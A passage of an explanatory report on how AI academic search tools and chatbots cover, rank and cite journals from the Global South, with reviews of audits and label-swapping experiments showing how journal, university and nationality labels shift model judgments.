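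For journals that Scopus does cover, searching abstracts removes one disadvantage of publishing in a language other than English. Elsevier chose abstracts "because they are always in English", so the software can match an English question to an article in Portuguese as easily as to one in English. But the summary cannot include details that appear only in an article's body. The FAQ also describes a list of "foundational papers", the works that the summarised papers cite most, in order of citation count. Authors in Scopus journals therefore largely decide which papers the list contains.

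Clarivate's research assistant searches only the Web of Science Core Collection, according to the company's *Web of Science Research Assistant*. This leaves out the SciELO Citation Index and the other regional databases on the same platform. The assistant accepts questions in several languages, but a researcher in São Paulo who asks in Portuguese still gets an answer from the Core Collection. Clarivate's *Web of Science Research Assistant elevates discovery with responsible AI* presents this restriction as a way to "minimize hallucinations and bias". The restriction probably does reduce invented references, since each citation has to match a record, but it can't correct a regional bias in the collection itself.

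Outsiders could once check how this assistant ranked papers. In *The reproducibility and interpretability of academic Ai search engines*, the librarian Aaron Tay describes testing an earlier version, in which a language model wrote an ordinary keyword search and displayed it. The assistant's top eight results were the same as those Web of Science returned for that search, in the same order. Clarivate says the assistant now finds articles similar in meaning to the question, adds keyword matches, and uses a "proprietary algorithm" to highlight the most valuable results. It does not say whether the algorithm uses a journal's rank or an article's citations to judge value.

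Clarivate also owns Primo Research Assistant, an add-on to the search box in many university libraries that has much wider coverage. It uses an index of about five billion records, although publishers can keep their content out of the assistant. The answer a student gets may therefore depend on which of Clarivate's two assistants the library has switched on.

### Tools built on wider databases

Elicit, a research assistant for finding and reviewing papers, searches 138 million papers from Semantic Scholar, OpenAlex and PubMed, the US National Library of Medicine's database. Unindexed journals can therefore appear in its results, and the company advertises OpenAlex's better coverage of the Global South. But Elicit's search and report features get their weekly updates from Semantic Scholar and PubMed, while OpenAlex supplies its daily alerts, so it is unclear how much of OpenAlex's wider coverage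 appears in ordinary searches. Elicit also removes incomplete records, though it does not say what counts as incomplete, and acknowledges gaps in its coverage of Chinese publications.

Consensus, which answers research questions by summarising papers, uses the Semantic Scholar database, according to *Consensus*, a page on the website of the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which runs the database. Booth says Consensus also uses OpenAlex. Undermind searches the titles and abstracts in Semantic Scholar, and full texts where it can get them, according to SMU Libraries at Singapore Management University. Booth says only paying users get the full-text search.

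Many academic search start-ups, perhaps most, build on data that Ai2 gives away, according to Tay's *Ai2 Paper Finder and Futurehouse PaperQA2*. Booth therefore questions how much a reviewer gains by running the same search in Elicit, Undermind and Consensus. If Semantic Scholar lacks an Indonesian journal, all three may miss it. Semantic Scholar's skew towards English affects these tools as well as training collections.

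Full-text access favours different journals from those in the selective indexes. Elicit reads a whole paper if it is free, or if the user has a subscription and installs a browser extension, but otherwise uses only the title and abstract. Tay (2025), in *A 2025 Deep Dive of Consensus*, makes the same point about Consensus and its competitors in fields where most articles are behind paywalls. As in the open training collections, a free journal outside Scopus can therefore contribute more text than a subscription journal inside it. Booth warns, however, that such tools skip PDFs they can't read.

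### Ranking by citations and journal standing

A regional article can be in a tool's database and still not reach the answer, because the tool chooses a few papers from many matches. According to Tay, Consensus first finds about 1,500 papers by keywords and meaning. It then reorders them by how well they match the question and by "research strength", which includes citation counts, recency and the journal's reputation. In the version Tay examined, a final step kept the top 20. A hospital survey from Ghana could easily be among the 1,500 but miss the top 20 because few people had cited it.

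Consensus also shows users the average journal quartile and citation count of the papers that answer "yes" to a question. SMU Libraries describe these figures as proxy signals of quality. A "Medical Mode" limits the search to 1,000 top medical journals, according to the TMC Library in Texas. That is a much tighter selection than Scopus makes.

Elicit lets users choose whether to filter journals by rank. The "Journal quality" slider described in Elicit's *Filter by journal quality* starts at "All", which includes unranked journals. The next setting, Q4, keeps every ranked journal and drops the rest. Elicit takes the ranks from SCImago, which calculates them from Scopus data, so moving the slider one step hides the journals that Scopus leaves out. That would remove more than nine in ten of the Brazilian journals that Kulczycki and colleagues counted. Users who wanted only to avoid the worst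 journals could not learn this from the slider's name.

Keenious, a search tool that uses about 167 million publications from OpenAlex, ranks papers first by relevance, then makes what the company calls modest adjustments based on several other signals. It moves up papers with more citations and those from publications on a Norwegian register of approved journals and publishers. Papers from unlisted publications get "no penalty", but they still drop when others move above them.

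Keenious also ranks papers higher if they are written in the language of the question, because English-language work dominates citation counts and a question in another language would otherwise return mostly English papers. The company does not report how well this works, but its explanation supports the concern that ranking by citations favours English.

Citation ranking does less harm to regional journals in a wide database than in a selective one. OpenAlex could count many of the Indonesian citations that the selective index missed in the Surabaya example, provided that the citing journals had supplied their reference lists. The tools compare as follows:

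| Tool | Where it searches | Use of citations or journal standing | Can it cite a journal that both selective indexes omit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scopus AI | Scopus abstracts since 2003 | Citation count helps decide which papers the summary includes | No |
| Web of Science Research Assistant | Core Collection | Undisclosed final ranking | No |
| Elicit | Semantic Scholar, OpenAlex and PubMed | Optional filter by journal quartile | Yes, unless the user sets the filter |
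| Consensus | Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex | Ranks partly by citations and journal reputation | Yes, though Medical Mode covers only 1,000 journals |
| Undermind | Semantic Scholar | Follows citation links between papers | Yes |
| Keenious | Most of OpenAlex's articles | Ranks partly by citations and a Norwegian register | Yes |
| Ai2 Asta | Semantic Scholar | The underlying search favours highly cited papers | Yes |
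| General chatbots | The web | Mostly undisclosed | Yes, if the search engine returns its page |

### How Ai2 Asta gets from a question to a citation

Ai2 launched its own research assistant, Asta, in August 2025 and has published more about how it works than most companies do. Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa (2025), in *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System*, describe the steps by which it writes a literature summary:

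1. **Rewriting the question.** Asta turns the question into two searches, one by keyword and one by meaning.
2. **Searching.** The keyword search covers about 108 million abstracts. The search by meaning covers passages of around 500 words from more than 12 million free full-text papers.
3. **Cutting.** Asta collects up to 256 passages and 20 abstracts. It scores them by shared words and similarity of meaning, reorders them with a second model, and keeps the best 50.
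4. **Quoting.** It extracts the most useful quotations and sorts them into themes, which become the sections of the summary.
5. **Writing.** It writes each section and cites either the papers it has quoted or papers that those quotations mention.

A regional article can drop out at several of these steps. If Semantic Scholar has no record of it, the search cannot find it. If Semantic Scholar has only its abstract, it competes for 20 places, while articles with free full text compete for 256. In the researchers' tests, Asta collected between 235 and 255 passages per question but never more than 19 abstracts, and for some questions it collected none. An article from a Brazilian journal would therefore have little chance of being collected if its full text were missing, even with a good English abstract.

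Ranking is another obstacle, because Semantic Scholar's search favours recent, highly cited papers and papers whose titles closely match the query. In the last step, Asta can also cite a paper that its search did not select if a quoted passage mentions it. This helps well-known work, but seldom helps articles that few other authors have cited.

Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa asked Asta ten questions about research evaluation on 29 October 2025 and again four days later. The first round produced 262 references. For one question, only 13 of the 38 references in the first summary appeared again in the second, while for another, 21 of 22 did. A single search that doesn't return a Ghanaian article is therefore weak evidence that Asta excludes it, because the same question might return it a few days later.

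Asta cited some obscure work. In the first round, 28 of the 262 references had no citations, and 56 had more than 100. When Algaba and colleagues tested what GPT-4o could recall, it suggested mostly highly cited papers. The two studies used different questions and measures, but searching evidently can bring in papers that a model would be unlikely to recall.

Asta also cites different journals from those that GPT-4o favoured, such as *Cell* and *JAMA*. Ai2's records of about 113,000 questions show that Asta most often cites arXiv, *PLOS ONE* and *Sustainability*, which publish large numbers of free papers. The 26 venues from which it has cited the most papers include neither *Cell* nor *JAMA*, and no journal from an African, Asian or Latin American publisher. Very large venues would top such a list even if Asta treated every paper alike, and their authors may come from anywhere. The study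 did not record authors' countries, so it cannot show whether work from the Global South makes up a smaller share of Asta's citations than of the papers in Semantic Scholar.

### Health questions in twelve countries

According to Kerche, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Web search in Latin America*, general chatbots often send queries to an existing search engine and select from the results, and their makers disclose little about how this works. These chatbots do not start from a database of journals, so they can find a free article on African Journals Online if the search engine returns it. Booth notes that subscribers can also connect ChatGPT or Claude to research tools such as Consensus. The chatbot then depends on that tool's database too.

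Three audits from 2026 examined which countries' sources AI search tools use. They counted websites and news outlets, not journals, so they can show whether the tools favour some countries but not whether journal indexing is the reason.

Zha and Chang (2026), in *Who Anchors AI Overviews in Health?*, studied the AI-written answers that Google shows above its search results. They took the ten most popular searches on each of 12 health topics, from diabetes to acupuncture, and ran them in May 2026 with the location set to each of 11 countries. They also put the questions in Chinese to Baidu, China's main search engine, and repeated them in another language in four of the Google countries, for a total of 1,920 searches. They then calculated the *localisation share*, the percentage of cited sources that come from the asker's own country:

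| Country | Questions in English | Questions in another language |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | 48.2% | |
| United Kingdom | 41.3% | |
| United States | 33.7% | |
| Canada | 27.7% | |
| Japan | 16.6% | 57.5% |
| Singapore | 11.5% | 40.2% |
| Norway | 8.5% | |
| Malaysia | 4.6% | 42.1% |
| South Korea | 2.7% | 36.4% |
| India | 2.3% | |
| Nigeria | 0.2% | |

The four countries at the top are all rich and mainly English-speaking. Elsewhere, Google cited mostly foreign sources when the question was in English, even in Norway, which has a well-developed health system. Zha and Chang could not tell whether Google passes over good local websites or finds few to cite.

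They identified local sources by the country code in the web address, such as .au for Australia or .ng for Nigeria, which undercounts them. *Punch* and *Vanguard*, two of Nigeria's biggest newspapers, use .com addresses, so they would not count as Nigerian. A Nigerian study in PubMed Central would count as American, because the archive has a .gov address. YouTube was the site that Google cited most in the United States and many other countries. Videos from MedSurge India, one of the most-cited channels, could not count as Indian.

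Few American organisations use the .us code, so Zha and Chang instead counted .gov and .edu addresses and four named health institutions as American. This leaves out American commercial sites, so the exact gap between the United States and Nigeria means little. Australia and Nigeria are easier to compare because the study used country codes for both, although Nigerian organisations may use theirs less often than Australian ones do.

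### The language of the question

Asking in a language other than English raised the localisation share in every case, from 3.5 times in Japan and Singapore to 13.5 times in South Korea. The location and the questions stayed the same, so the language must account for most of the increase. South Korea's share was almost as low as India's when the question was in English, but more than a third of the sources were South Korean when it was in Korean. A low share in English therefore does not prove that a country lacks usable websites.

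The results for Malaysia and Singapore should be interpreted with some caution. Zha and Chang describe the second language as each country's main native language, but they translated the questions only into Chinese, Korean and Japanese. The questions for both countries were therefore apparently in Chinese, although Malaysia's national language is Malay and most Malaysians would not ask their questions in Chinese.

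A change of language may help less in Nigeria. English is the official language, and hospitals and health agencies already publish much of their material in English, where it competes with American and British pages. Zha and Chang did not test Hausa or Yoruba, or Hindi in India.

In a second audit, *Sources of Truth*, Nguyen, Noorily and colleagues (2026) asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI answers 20 mental health questions in English in June and July 2026. They translated three of the questions into Spanish, Japanese, Ukrainian, Hindi, Nepali and Twi, a language of Ghana and the only African language in the audit. They repeated each question five times, with and without a request to list sources, and recorded 15,942 citations.

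Answers to the three questions asked in every language cited an average of 12.3 sources in English and 9.2 in other languages, but products differed widely. ChatGPT gave no sources in 33% of its Twi answers and 23% of its Japanese ones, and Google gave none for 30% of the Hindi questions. Perplexity cited about the same number in every language.

Nguyen and colleagues also measured how much counting by country code understates the share of suitable sources. Only 2.5% of the citations for Twi questions led to websites with a matching country code. Including pages on other websites whose addresses indicated the right language raised the figure to 37.6%. For Spanish, it rose from 11.3% to 46.2%.

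But many of the added pages were not local. The Spanish ones were mostly translations on US government websites, such as the Spanish section of MedlinePlus, a health encyclopedia. Such a page may explain depression well to someone in Bogotá but not help them find treatment there. Foreign governments had written many of the Ukrainian pages for refugees. Counting by country code misses local organisations with .com addresses, and counting by language includes foreign websites, so the true local share is probably between the two figures.

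Everyone who entered the questions was in the United States, which may have biased the answers towards American sources. The Twi results show what a Ghanaian in Boston might see, and someone in Kumasi could get a different list.

This audit also gives a rough idea of how often everyday answers draw on journals. For English questions, 21.6% of citations led to academic sources, a category that includes PubMed, universities and publishers. Government and commercial health sites each received slightly more. The academic share rose to 56.9% for questions about whether a treatment works, so any bias in the choice of journals would matter most there. Asking for a list of sources raised the overall academic share by less than one percentage point. Nguyen and colleagues did not record which journals the answers cited or where those journals came from.

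A few of the citations suggest that similar wording can affect which sources are cited as much as a source's reputation does. A question about anxiety medication produced a link to Wikipedia's article on mayonnaise, along with a dozen links to the Mayo Clinic.

### News about Latin America

Neither health audit ran a conventional search for comparison, so neither can show whether the bias toward foreign sources comes from the AI or the underlying search engine. Kerche and colleagues made that comparison for news. They chose 1,901 events from April and May 2025 in nine Latin American countries and wrote a question about each. They put the questions to Google, Bing and Yahoo, and to four language models with web search (GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Grok 3 and Perplexity Sonar). They varied the language and the user's location, making 49,207 requests in all.

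They also identified local sources more thoroughly than Zha and Chang did. When a web address had no country code, they checked where the site was registered and, failing that, where most of its visitors came from. They then classified the 500 most common news sites by hand.

When people asked in their own country and language, an average of 41.3% of the news outlets that the search engines returned were domestic. The models returned smaller domestic shares, from 3.6 percentage points lower for GPT-4o mini to 11.6 lower for Perplexity. Most of the foreign coverage was therefore already in ordinary search results. Some foreign coverage was reasonable, since 771 of the events involved more than one country. When people asked in English or from the United States, the results were mixed, and some models returned a larger domestic share than the search engines did.

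For questions in English about events in a single country, all four models also drew on a narrower range of news sites than the search engines did. In Spanish, Portuguese and French, GPT-4o mini and Perplexity still used a narrower range than the search engines, but Grok used a wider one.

These models are old, and current ones may search differently. The differences between countries may persist, because they also appeared in the search engines. Only Brazil and Argentina had average domestic shares above 50%, and countries with more registered websites generally had higher shares. Journal indexing cannot explain this pattern, because Scopus and Web of Science do not select news outlets. A small web presence could similarly limit how often AI search tools cite a country's journals, even if both indexes covered all of them.

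## How a source's name changes what a model believes

Search tools often give a language model an article's text along with source labels, such as the names of the journal and the authors' universities. To test whether these labels matter, researchers give a model the same text under different labels and compare its answers. These experiments show that a label can change which paper a model recommends, which of two facts it reports and how highly it scores a study. Most of the experiments test well-known journals, universities or types of source, and none compares a journal inside a selective index with one outside it.

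### Choosing between journals

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether the name of a journal or conference affects which paper a model chooses. The researchers took recent preprints and had ChatGPT write two differently worded versions of each title and abstract. They labelled the two versions with different venues and asked twelve models which paper better suited a university seminar. They paired each of the 50 venues with every other and calculated the percentage of comparisons each won. A venue whose name made no difference would win about half.

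The *New England Journal of Medicine* won 96% of its comparisons when the papers were about health but only 19% when they were about computer vision, so the models were not just picking the most famous name. It is harder to defend their ranking of *Symmetry*, a physics and mathematics journal, above a specialist workshop on machine translation for papers about computational linguistics. Khan and colleagues suggest that the models may favour general prestige or be unfamiliar with some venues. If unfamiliarity counts against a venue, it would also count against an Indonesian journal that seldom appears in English-language training text.

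The researchers also replaced the venues' names with their h5-index, a citation measure from Google Scholar. A journal has an h5-index of 40 if 40 of its articles from the last five complete years have at least 40 citations each. The models consistently favoured the higher number, but they were much less consistent about other credentials. For example, they often treated a news outlet described as "established in" a given year differently from one whose equivalent age was given in years.

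Google Scholar covers far more journals than Scopus, so its h5-index does not simply reproduce Scopus's selection. But a journal that serves a few specialists will have a low score however good it is, and most of the African journals that Amboka and colleagues looked for have no score. If a tool gave its model the journal's h5-index with every article, the model would probably rely less on these journals.

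Preferences among journals and conferences were weaker than preferences among news outlets, and stronger in larger models than in smaller ones. Where models had strong preferences, they ranked sources similarly, perhaps because their developers trained them on much of the same web text. Asking a second chatbot may therefore do little to correct the first one's preferences.

A model's ranking of a source depends on more than how often the source appears in training text. Khan and colleagues searched ten training collections for news outlets' names near the phrase "journalistic standards". Fox News appeared more often than CNN and the BBC, but models ranked it low and the other two high. Later training matters too, since two models built on the same base had markedly different preferences. More mentions of a Ghanaian journal might therefore help a model recall it without making the model favour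 it.

Telling models not to favour any news outlet had little effect, and sometimes increased their preference for left-leaning and centrist outlets. The researchers gave the models three articles about each of 3,855 events, one each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. Swapping the outlets' names changed which articles the models chose. The researchers tested the instruction only on news, and it might work better for journals, where the models' preferences are weaker.

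Models did respond to more specific instructions in a shopping test. When told to prioritise price, GPT-4.1 Nano chose the cheapest seller 70% of the time, up from 48.4%. Asking a model to compare sample sizes might similarly work better than asking it not to be biased, but nobody tested that here.

All 50 venues came from Google Scholar's top-ten lists for five fields, and none is an African or Latin American journal. The experiment shows how models choose among prominent venues but gives only indirect evidence about obscure ones.

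### Which of two facts a model reports

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) studied how 13 openly available models handle knowledge conflicts, in which two documents disagree about a fact. Each of the 7,440 conflicts consisted of two tables that differed in one detail, such as a date of birth. The tables described people, buildings and organisations from an existing fictional set, so the models could not already know the answers. The researchers gave the tables invented sources and asked the models to choose between answers A and B. They showed every conflict in both orders because models tend to favour one position.

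To measure a source's influence, the researchers subtracted the probability of an answer without labels from its probability with them:

*source preference = P(A with labels) − P(A without labels)*

P(A) is the probability of answer A as a share of A and B together. Suppose two unlabelled tables give different birth dates for an engineer, and a model assigns a probability of 0.45 to each answer and the remaining 0.10 to other words. P(A) is then 0.45 ÷ 0.90 = 0.50. When the researchers attribute table A to a government registry and table B to a social media user, the probabilities become 0.576 and 0.324, and P(A) rises to 0.576 ÷ 0.90 = 0.64. The source preference is the difference, 0.64 − 0.50 = 0.14, or 14 percentage points towards the registry.

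Subtracting the first figure removes any preference the model had without the labels. If A's share had already been 0.64 without them, the source preference would be zero. A shift of 0.14 can reverse an answer when the two options start almost level, but it makes no visible difference when the model already strongly favours one, so it does not mean that the label changes 14% of the answers.

On average, the models preferred government agencies to newspapers, and newspapers to individuals, whether named people or social media users. Eleven of the 13 ranked both government agencies and newspapers above both kinds of individual. All 13 favoured a table with a named source over one marked as having no source available. They also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and social media accounts with more followers. The sources did not include journals, but this preference for popularity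 resembles the preference for a high h5-index.

Most models slightly preferred a newspaper from the same place as the person or thing in question to one from elsewhere. If this held for journals, a Ghanaian journal might have a small advantage over a British one on a question about Ghanaian hospitals. However, the newspapers came from imaginary towns, which had no associations with wealth, language or scientific reputation. The result shows that being local is not a disadvantage in itself, but the test did not cover local sources from countries that English-language text associates with weak research.

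The researchers repeated part of the test with a third option, that the question could not be answered. This was the best answer because nothing in the tables could settle the conflict. Even so, eight of the 13 models gave it an average probability below 10% when the tables had no labels. Most models still ranked the source types in the same order. The test format did not allow models to report both figures and explain that the studies disagree, as they could in ordinary use.

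Schuster and colleagues also asked the models which of two sources was more credible. In 139 of 195 comparisons, the stated preference went in the same direction as the preference shown in the models' choices but was significantly stronger. In 38, it went in the opposite direction. Khan and colleagues found a similar mismatch, so a chatbot's stated view of Nigerian journals is a poor guide to how it will use them.

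### When repetition outweighs the source

A model's preference for official sources proved easy to reverse. Schuster and colleagues set a government agency, the type of source that models trusted most, against social media users, the type they trusted least. They then presented the social media answer in three ways:

- **Two tables from two users.** All 13 models now favoured the social media answer. The source preference changed by an average of 33.9 percentage points.
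- **The same table twice from one user.** Again all the models favoured the social media answer, with an average change of 30.0 points, although no additional source supported it.
- **One table naming two users.** The models continued to favour the government agency, and the average change was only 6.2 points.

Repeating the text therefore had a much larger effect than adding a second source. Telling the models to assess the sources and disregard repetition weakened the effect, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Extra training of one small model worked better.

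This could favour research that other authors repeat often. Suppose a British study's infection rate appears in the original article, a review and two later papers, while a Ghanaian study's rate appears only in the original article. A search tool might return four passages with the British figure and one with the Ghanaian. The repetition could outweigh any preference for a local source, even if all four passages rely on the same British patients. A tool like Asta, which works from dozens of passages, could include many such duplicates.

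The same mechanism would help any widely repeated finding, including an Indonesian one, regardless of the journal's name or country. Selective indexing could contribute indirectly if authors mostly find and cite indexed work. The evidence for an effect on real research is limited because the experiment used exact copies of short tables. Authors usually reword a finding and cite the original study, which might help a model recognise that several passages report the same result.

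### Changing the authors' universities

Other researchers have tested the effect of labels by asking models to review the same paper with the author's university changed. Economists test employers in a similar way, by sending out identical CVs under different names.

*Justice in Judgment* (Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 252 papers submitted to a leading machine-learning conference in 2025, half of which the conference had accepted. The models scored each paper from 1 to 10, with the paper attributed in turn to eight highly ranked and eight lower-ranked universities. The study recorded both the *final score*, which is the whole number the model gives, and the *expected score*, which is the average of the possible scores weighted by the probability the model assigns to each.

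For example, a model that assigns a probability of 0.7 to a score of 6 and 0.3 to a score of 5 has an expected score of 5.7. If a different university changes the probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4, the expected score falls to 5.6, but the final score is still 6. The table shows how often each group of universities received the higher score for accepted papers:

| Model | Final score: higher-ranked university ahead | Final score: lower-ranked university ahead | Final score: tied | Expected score: higher-ranked ahead | Expected score: lower-ranked ahead |
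|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 4.3% | 1.5% | 94.2% | 68.6% | 26.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.7% | 1.1% | 97.2% | 56.8% | 27.7% |
| Mistral Small | 14.0% | 5.5% | 80.5% | 65.3% | 29.8% |
| QwQ 32B | 22.7% | 9.8% | 67.5% | 49.8% | 29.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 15.3% | 6.2% | 78.5% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 25.2% | 7.4% | 67.4% | Not reported | Not reported |

All nine models favoured papers labelled as coming from higher-ranked universities, but most final scores were ties. The preference appeared more often in the expected scores, where even a difference of a hundredth of a point counted. The label mattered most for borderline papers. QwQ 32B rejected 3.2% of the accepted papers when they were labelled with higher-ranked universities and 7.9% when they were labelled with lower-ranked ones.

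Some reviews mentioned the university. Gemini listed the University of Lagos as a minor concern because it raised "a flag for potential resource constraints", although Gemini had reviewed the same paper under other names. Another review called Carnegie Mellon University a good sign. In a few cases, a model gave a paper from a lesser-known university the benefit of the doubt.

The researchers sorted the universities by rank, using four published rankings, so the test does not isolate the effect of region. One of those rankings, by Times Higher Education, counts papers in Scopus-indexed journals. The models did not see the rankings, but they may have learned about universities' reputations from text that relied on them. An index could therefore influence a model's judgement even if the model never saw a list of indexed journals.

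Macharla Vasu and colleagues also changed the author's record. For every model, in at least a fifth of comparisons, authors with 100 publications in top venues received higher scores than authors with none, and the reverse was rare. A scholar with a long record in unindexed Brazilian journals might look more like an author with no top-venue publications, but the researchers did not test that case.

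### Prestige or region?

Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?*, came closer to testing the effect of region. They gave four models 330 economics papers, each attributed in turn to an author from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Harvard, the London School of Economics, the University of Cape Town, Nanyang Technological University in Singapore or Chulalongkorn University in Thailand. They also submitted each paper anonymously, so they could distinguish a bonus for a famous university from a penalty for another.

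All four models scored papers higher when they came from MIT or Harvard than when they were anonymous, and three did so for the London School of Economics. Penalties were less common. Gemma 3 marked down the papers from all three universities outside the United States and Britain, while Claude 3.5 Haiku heavily penalised Chulalongkorn. An author from Cape Town would usually be at a disadvantage to one from MIT, but more often because the models raised MIT's score than because they lowered Cape Town's.

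These results still do not separate the effect of a university's prestige from that of its location. The three universities outside the United States and Britain are respected in their own countries but less famous for economics. Singapore is also richer than Britain, so national income alone cannot explain the pattern. A clearer test would compare a leading university in a poor country with an obscure one in a rich country.

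A university's prestige can matter even when the country stays the same. In *Prestige over merit*, Howell, Wang and colleagues (2025) attributed ten published papers to two elite American universities and two less prestigious ones nearby, then ran GPT-4o mini more than 400,000 times. Its quality scores for the two groups differed by only about 0.6%, but low prestige raised the rate at which it recommended rejection from 6.7% to 7.2%. Most of that increase came from the biological sciences.

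Removing names does not always hide the authors. Before the main test, GPT-4o mini correctly identified who wrote six of the ten papers from the text alone, so Howell and colleagues had to rewrite the titles and abstracts. The papers came from a leading American journal, and some had received press coverage. A model would probably find it harder to identify who wrote a little-known Ghanaian survey, so well-known groups might keep some advantage even without names.

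### The author's nationality

A label can also name a country directly. In *Source framing triggers systematic bias in large language models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) asked four models how much they agreed with 4,800 short statements that the models themselves had written on 24 subjects, such as vaccination, climate policy and international politics. The researchers presented some statements without a source and attributed others to a person of a given nationality or to another AI model, and collected 192,000 assessments.

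When no source was given, the four models' assessments agreed with one another more than 90% of the time, according to *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, the University of Zurich's account of the study. When the researchers attributed the same statements to "a person from China", agreement with the statements fell sharply in all four models, including the Chinese model DeepSeek. On geopolitical subjects such as Taiwan's sovereignty, DeepSeek's agreement fell by as much as 75%.

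This is strong evidence that an author's nationality can change a model's assessment of a text, but weaker evidence that it changes the assessment of research, because the statements were arguments about controversial subjects. A model may associate a Chinese author with a particular position on Taiwan, but that association would not apply to a malaria drug trial. The study also provides little evidence about poor countries in general, since China is a scientific power and a frequent subject of political dispute.

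Thelwall and Kurt (2025), in *Research evaluation with ChatGPT*, gave GPT-4o mini the titles and abstracts of 117,650 real articles from 26 fields and asked it to score each from 1 to 4 by the criteria of Britain's national research assessment. They compared the scores by the first author's country, for the ten countries with the most articles in Scopus. Canadian articles tended to score higher in every field. Articles from most of the other nine countries also tended to score higher, with India as the main exception. English-speaking countries had no clear advantage over Italy, France or Germany.

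GPT-4o mini saw only titles and abstracts, with no stated country, and the study compared different articles rather than the same article under different country labels. Indian articles may have scored lower because their authors had less money for research, because their abstracts used a less familiar style, or because the model undervalued their subjects. The data cannot separate bias from quality, and they exclude journals outside Scopus.

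The study suggests that language could affect scores even without any label. In veterinary science, medicine and agriculture, a disproportionate number of the lowest-scoring journals came from countries where English is not the main language. Some published mainly in other languages and had short English abstracts. Longer abstracts received higher scores in all 26 fields. Most of that difference probably arose because more-cited journals publish longer abstracts, but a small part remained after Thelwall and Kurt allowed for this. A good article with a brief translated abstract might therefore score slightly lower even when the model isn't told where it came from.

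### How people respond to the same labels

People also judge research by its source. In 2017, Matthew Harris of Imperial College London and colleagues published an experiment in which 347 English clinicians rated the same research abstracts twice, a month apart, on strength of evidence, relevance and whether they would refer them to a colleague. The researchers switched the source between a high-income and a low-income country and did not tell the clinicians the purpose of the study. Smith (2017) stresses in *Strong evidence of bias against research from low income countries* that this design controls for the quality of the research and the person judging it.

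On average, clinicians rated an abstract as more relevant and were more willing to recommend it when it appeared to come from a rich country. Smith calls this strong evidence of bias. *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review*, which reports a later experiment covering more disciplines, describes the improvement as slight. Both can be right, because a well-designed experiment can establish a small effect with confidence.

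An earlier American experiment by the same group had mixed results. Harris and colleagues (2015) invited the faculty of every accredited American school of public health, and 899 professors (9.8%) took part. Each rated four abstracts. For one abstract, they were more likely to recommend the study to a colleague if it seemed to come from a high-income country. The results for the other three were inconclusive, and ratings of the strength of the evidence showed no country bias.

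Fame can have a much larger effect. Pataranutaporn and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers invited 3,300 people to review a finance paper written by a Nobel laureate and a little-known colleague. When reviewers saw the laureate's name, 22.6% recommended rejection, compared with 48.2% when they saw no name and 65.4% when they saw the colleague's.

None of these studies tested people and models in the same way, so we can't tell from them which are more biased. Models may have learned some of their preferences from what people write. Smith reports that an American affiliation can raise a paper's citations by 20%, and thinks this is probably because citation databases favour American journals and Americans cite one another. Citation measures such as the h5-index would then carry some of that advantage into a model's choices. One widely used model can repeat the same preference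 in millions of answers, whereas 347 clinicians will disagree among themselves.

### When a journal's name is good evidence

If one journal checks its articles more carefully than another, its name is evidence that they are more reliable, especially when a model has only short extracts to compare. The larger the difference in reliability between the journals, the more the name should count.

As an invented example, suppose that 90% of the figures in a British journal and 80% of those in a Ghanaian journal are correct, and that errors in the two are independent. The journals give different infection rates, and exactly one is right. The chance that the British figure is right and the Ghanaian one wrong is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, and the chance of the reverse is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. The probability that the British figure is right is therefore 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.08), or about 69%. A model with no other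 evidence should favour the British figure, but a model that chose it with 95% confidence would be relying too heavily on the journal's name.

There is some evidence that journals' reputations reflect differences in their articles. When Pataranutaporn and colleagues had models score anonymous economics papers, the scores fell steadily with journal rank. Papers from unranked journals scored about 0.8 to 1.2 points lower on a six-point scale than those from the top quarter of ranked journals. But the unranked papers came from only ten journals, all run by for-profit open access publishers, so they are weak evidence about a free journal run by an African medical association. The models' scores also don't directly measure whether the findings are true.

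*LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (Gong, Li and Zhou, 2026) found a similar connection in eight fields. The researchers trained models to predict which of four tiers of journal had published a study, using only a short description of its question and theory. Guessing would give 25% accuracy. The best model in each field scored from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology. A journal's tier therefore reflects something about the ideas it publishes. The researchers treat tier as a proxy for quality, but it could also reflect editors' taste for familiar subjects.

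The journal's name should matter less as the model is given more of the article. Gemma could hardly distinguish the economics papers by journal rank when given only 1% of their text, but distinguished them clearly when given half or more. A model that has both hospital surveys in full can compare how many patients they included, how the staff tested them and when. If the Ghanaian survey is larger and more recent, the British journal's better average record is a poor reason to prefer its figure.

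A journal's record should also be relevant to the question. A British journal may have excellent statistical reviewers who know little about Ghanaian hospitals, while a local reviewer might notice that a laboratory had stopped testing for part of the year. Index status is an even less direct guide to a single finding, since Scopus can drop a journal for publishing late. A model's preference for a journal is harder to justify if the search tool has already ranked the articles by citations or journal standing, because the model then counts much the same evidence twice.

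### Comparing indexed and unindexed journals

An experiment on indexing would have to separate its effect from the effects of a journal's country and fame. A journal's name often reveals its country but seldom whether it is indexed. If a model chose a British journal in Scopus over a Nigerian journal outside it, the cause could be the journals' countries, citations, name recognition or indexing.

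Researchers could label the same abstract with four journals of similar size and subject, one indexed and one unindexed from each of Nigeria and Britain. A preference for both British journals would suggest a regional effect, while a preference for the indexed journal within each country would suggest an effect of indexing or of something that goes with it, such as more citations. To isolate index status, they could invent journal names, as Schuster and colleagues invented newspapers, and add a line stating whether Scopus covers the journal.

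*The role of geographic bias in knowledge diffusion*, a review of similar experiments with people, describes a 2000 study by Christakis in which 264 American physicians rated articles and abstracts attributed to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, to a less prestigious journal, or to no journal. Including versions with no journal named would be useful with models too, because it would show whether an unindexed journal's name lowers an article's rating or an indexed journal's name raises it.

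## Whether the missing literature changes the answer

A model can cite mostly American and British papers and still give the right answer, because the authors it leaves out may have found the same thing. Missing research does harm only if including it would have changed what the model told the user. That could happen in four ways:

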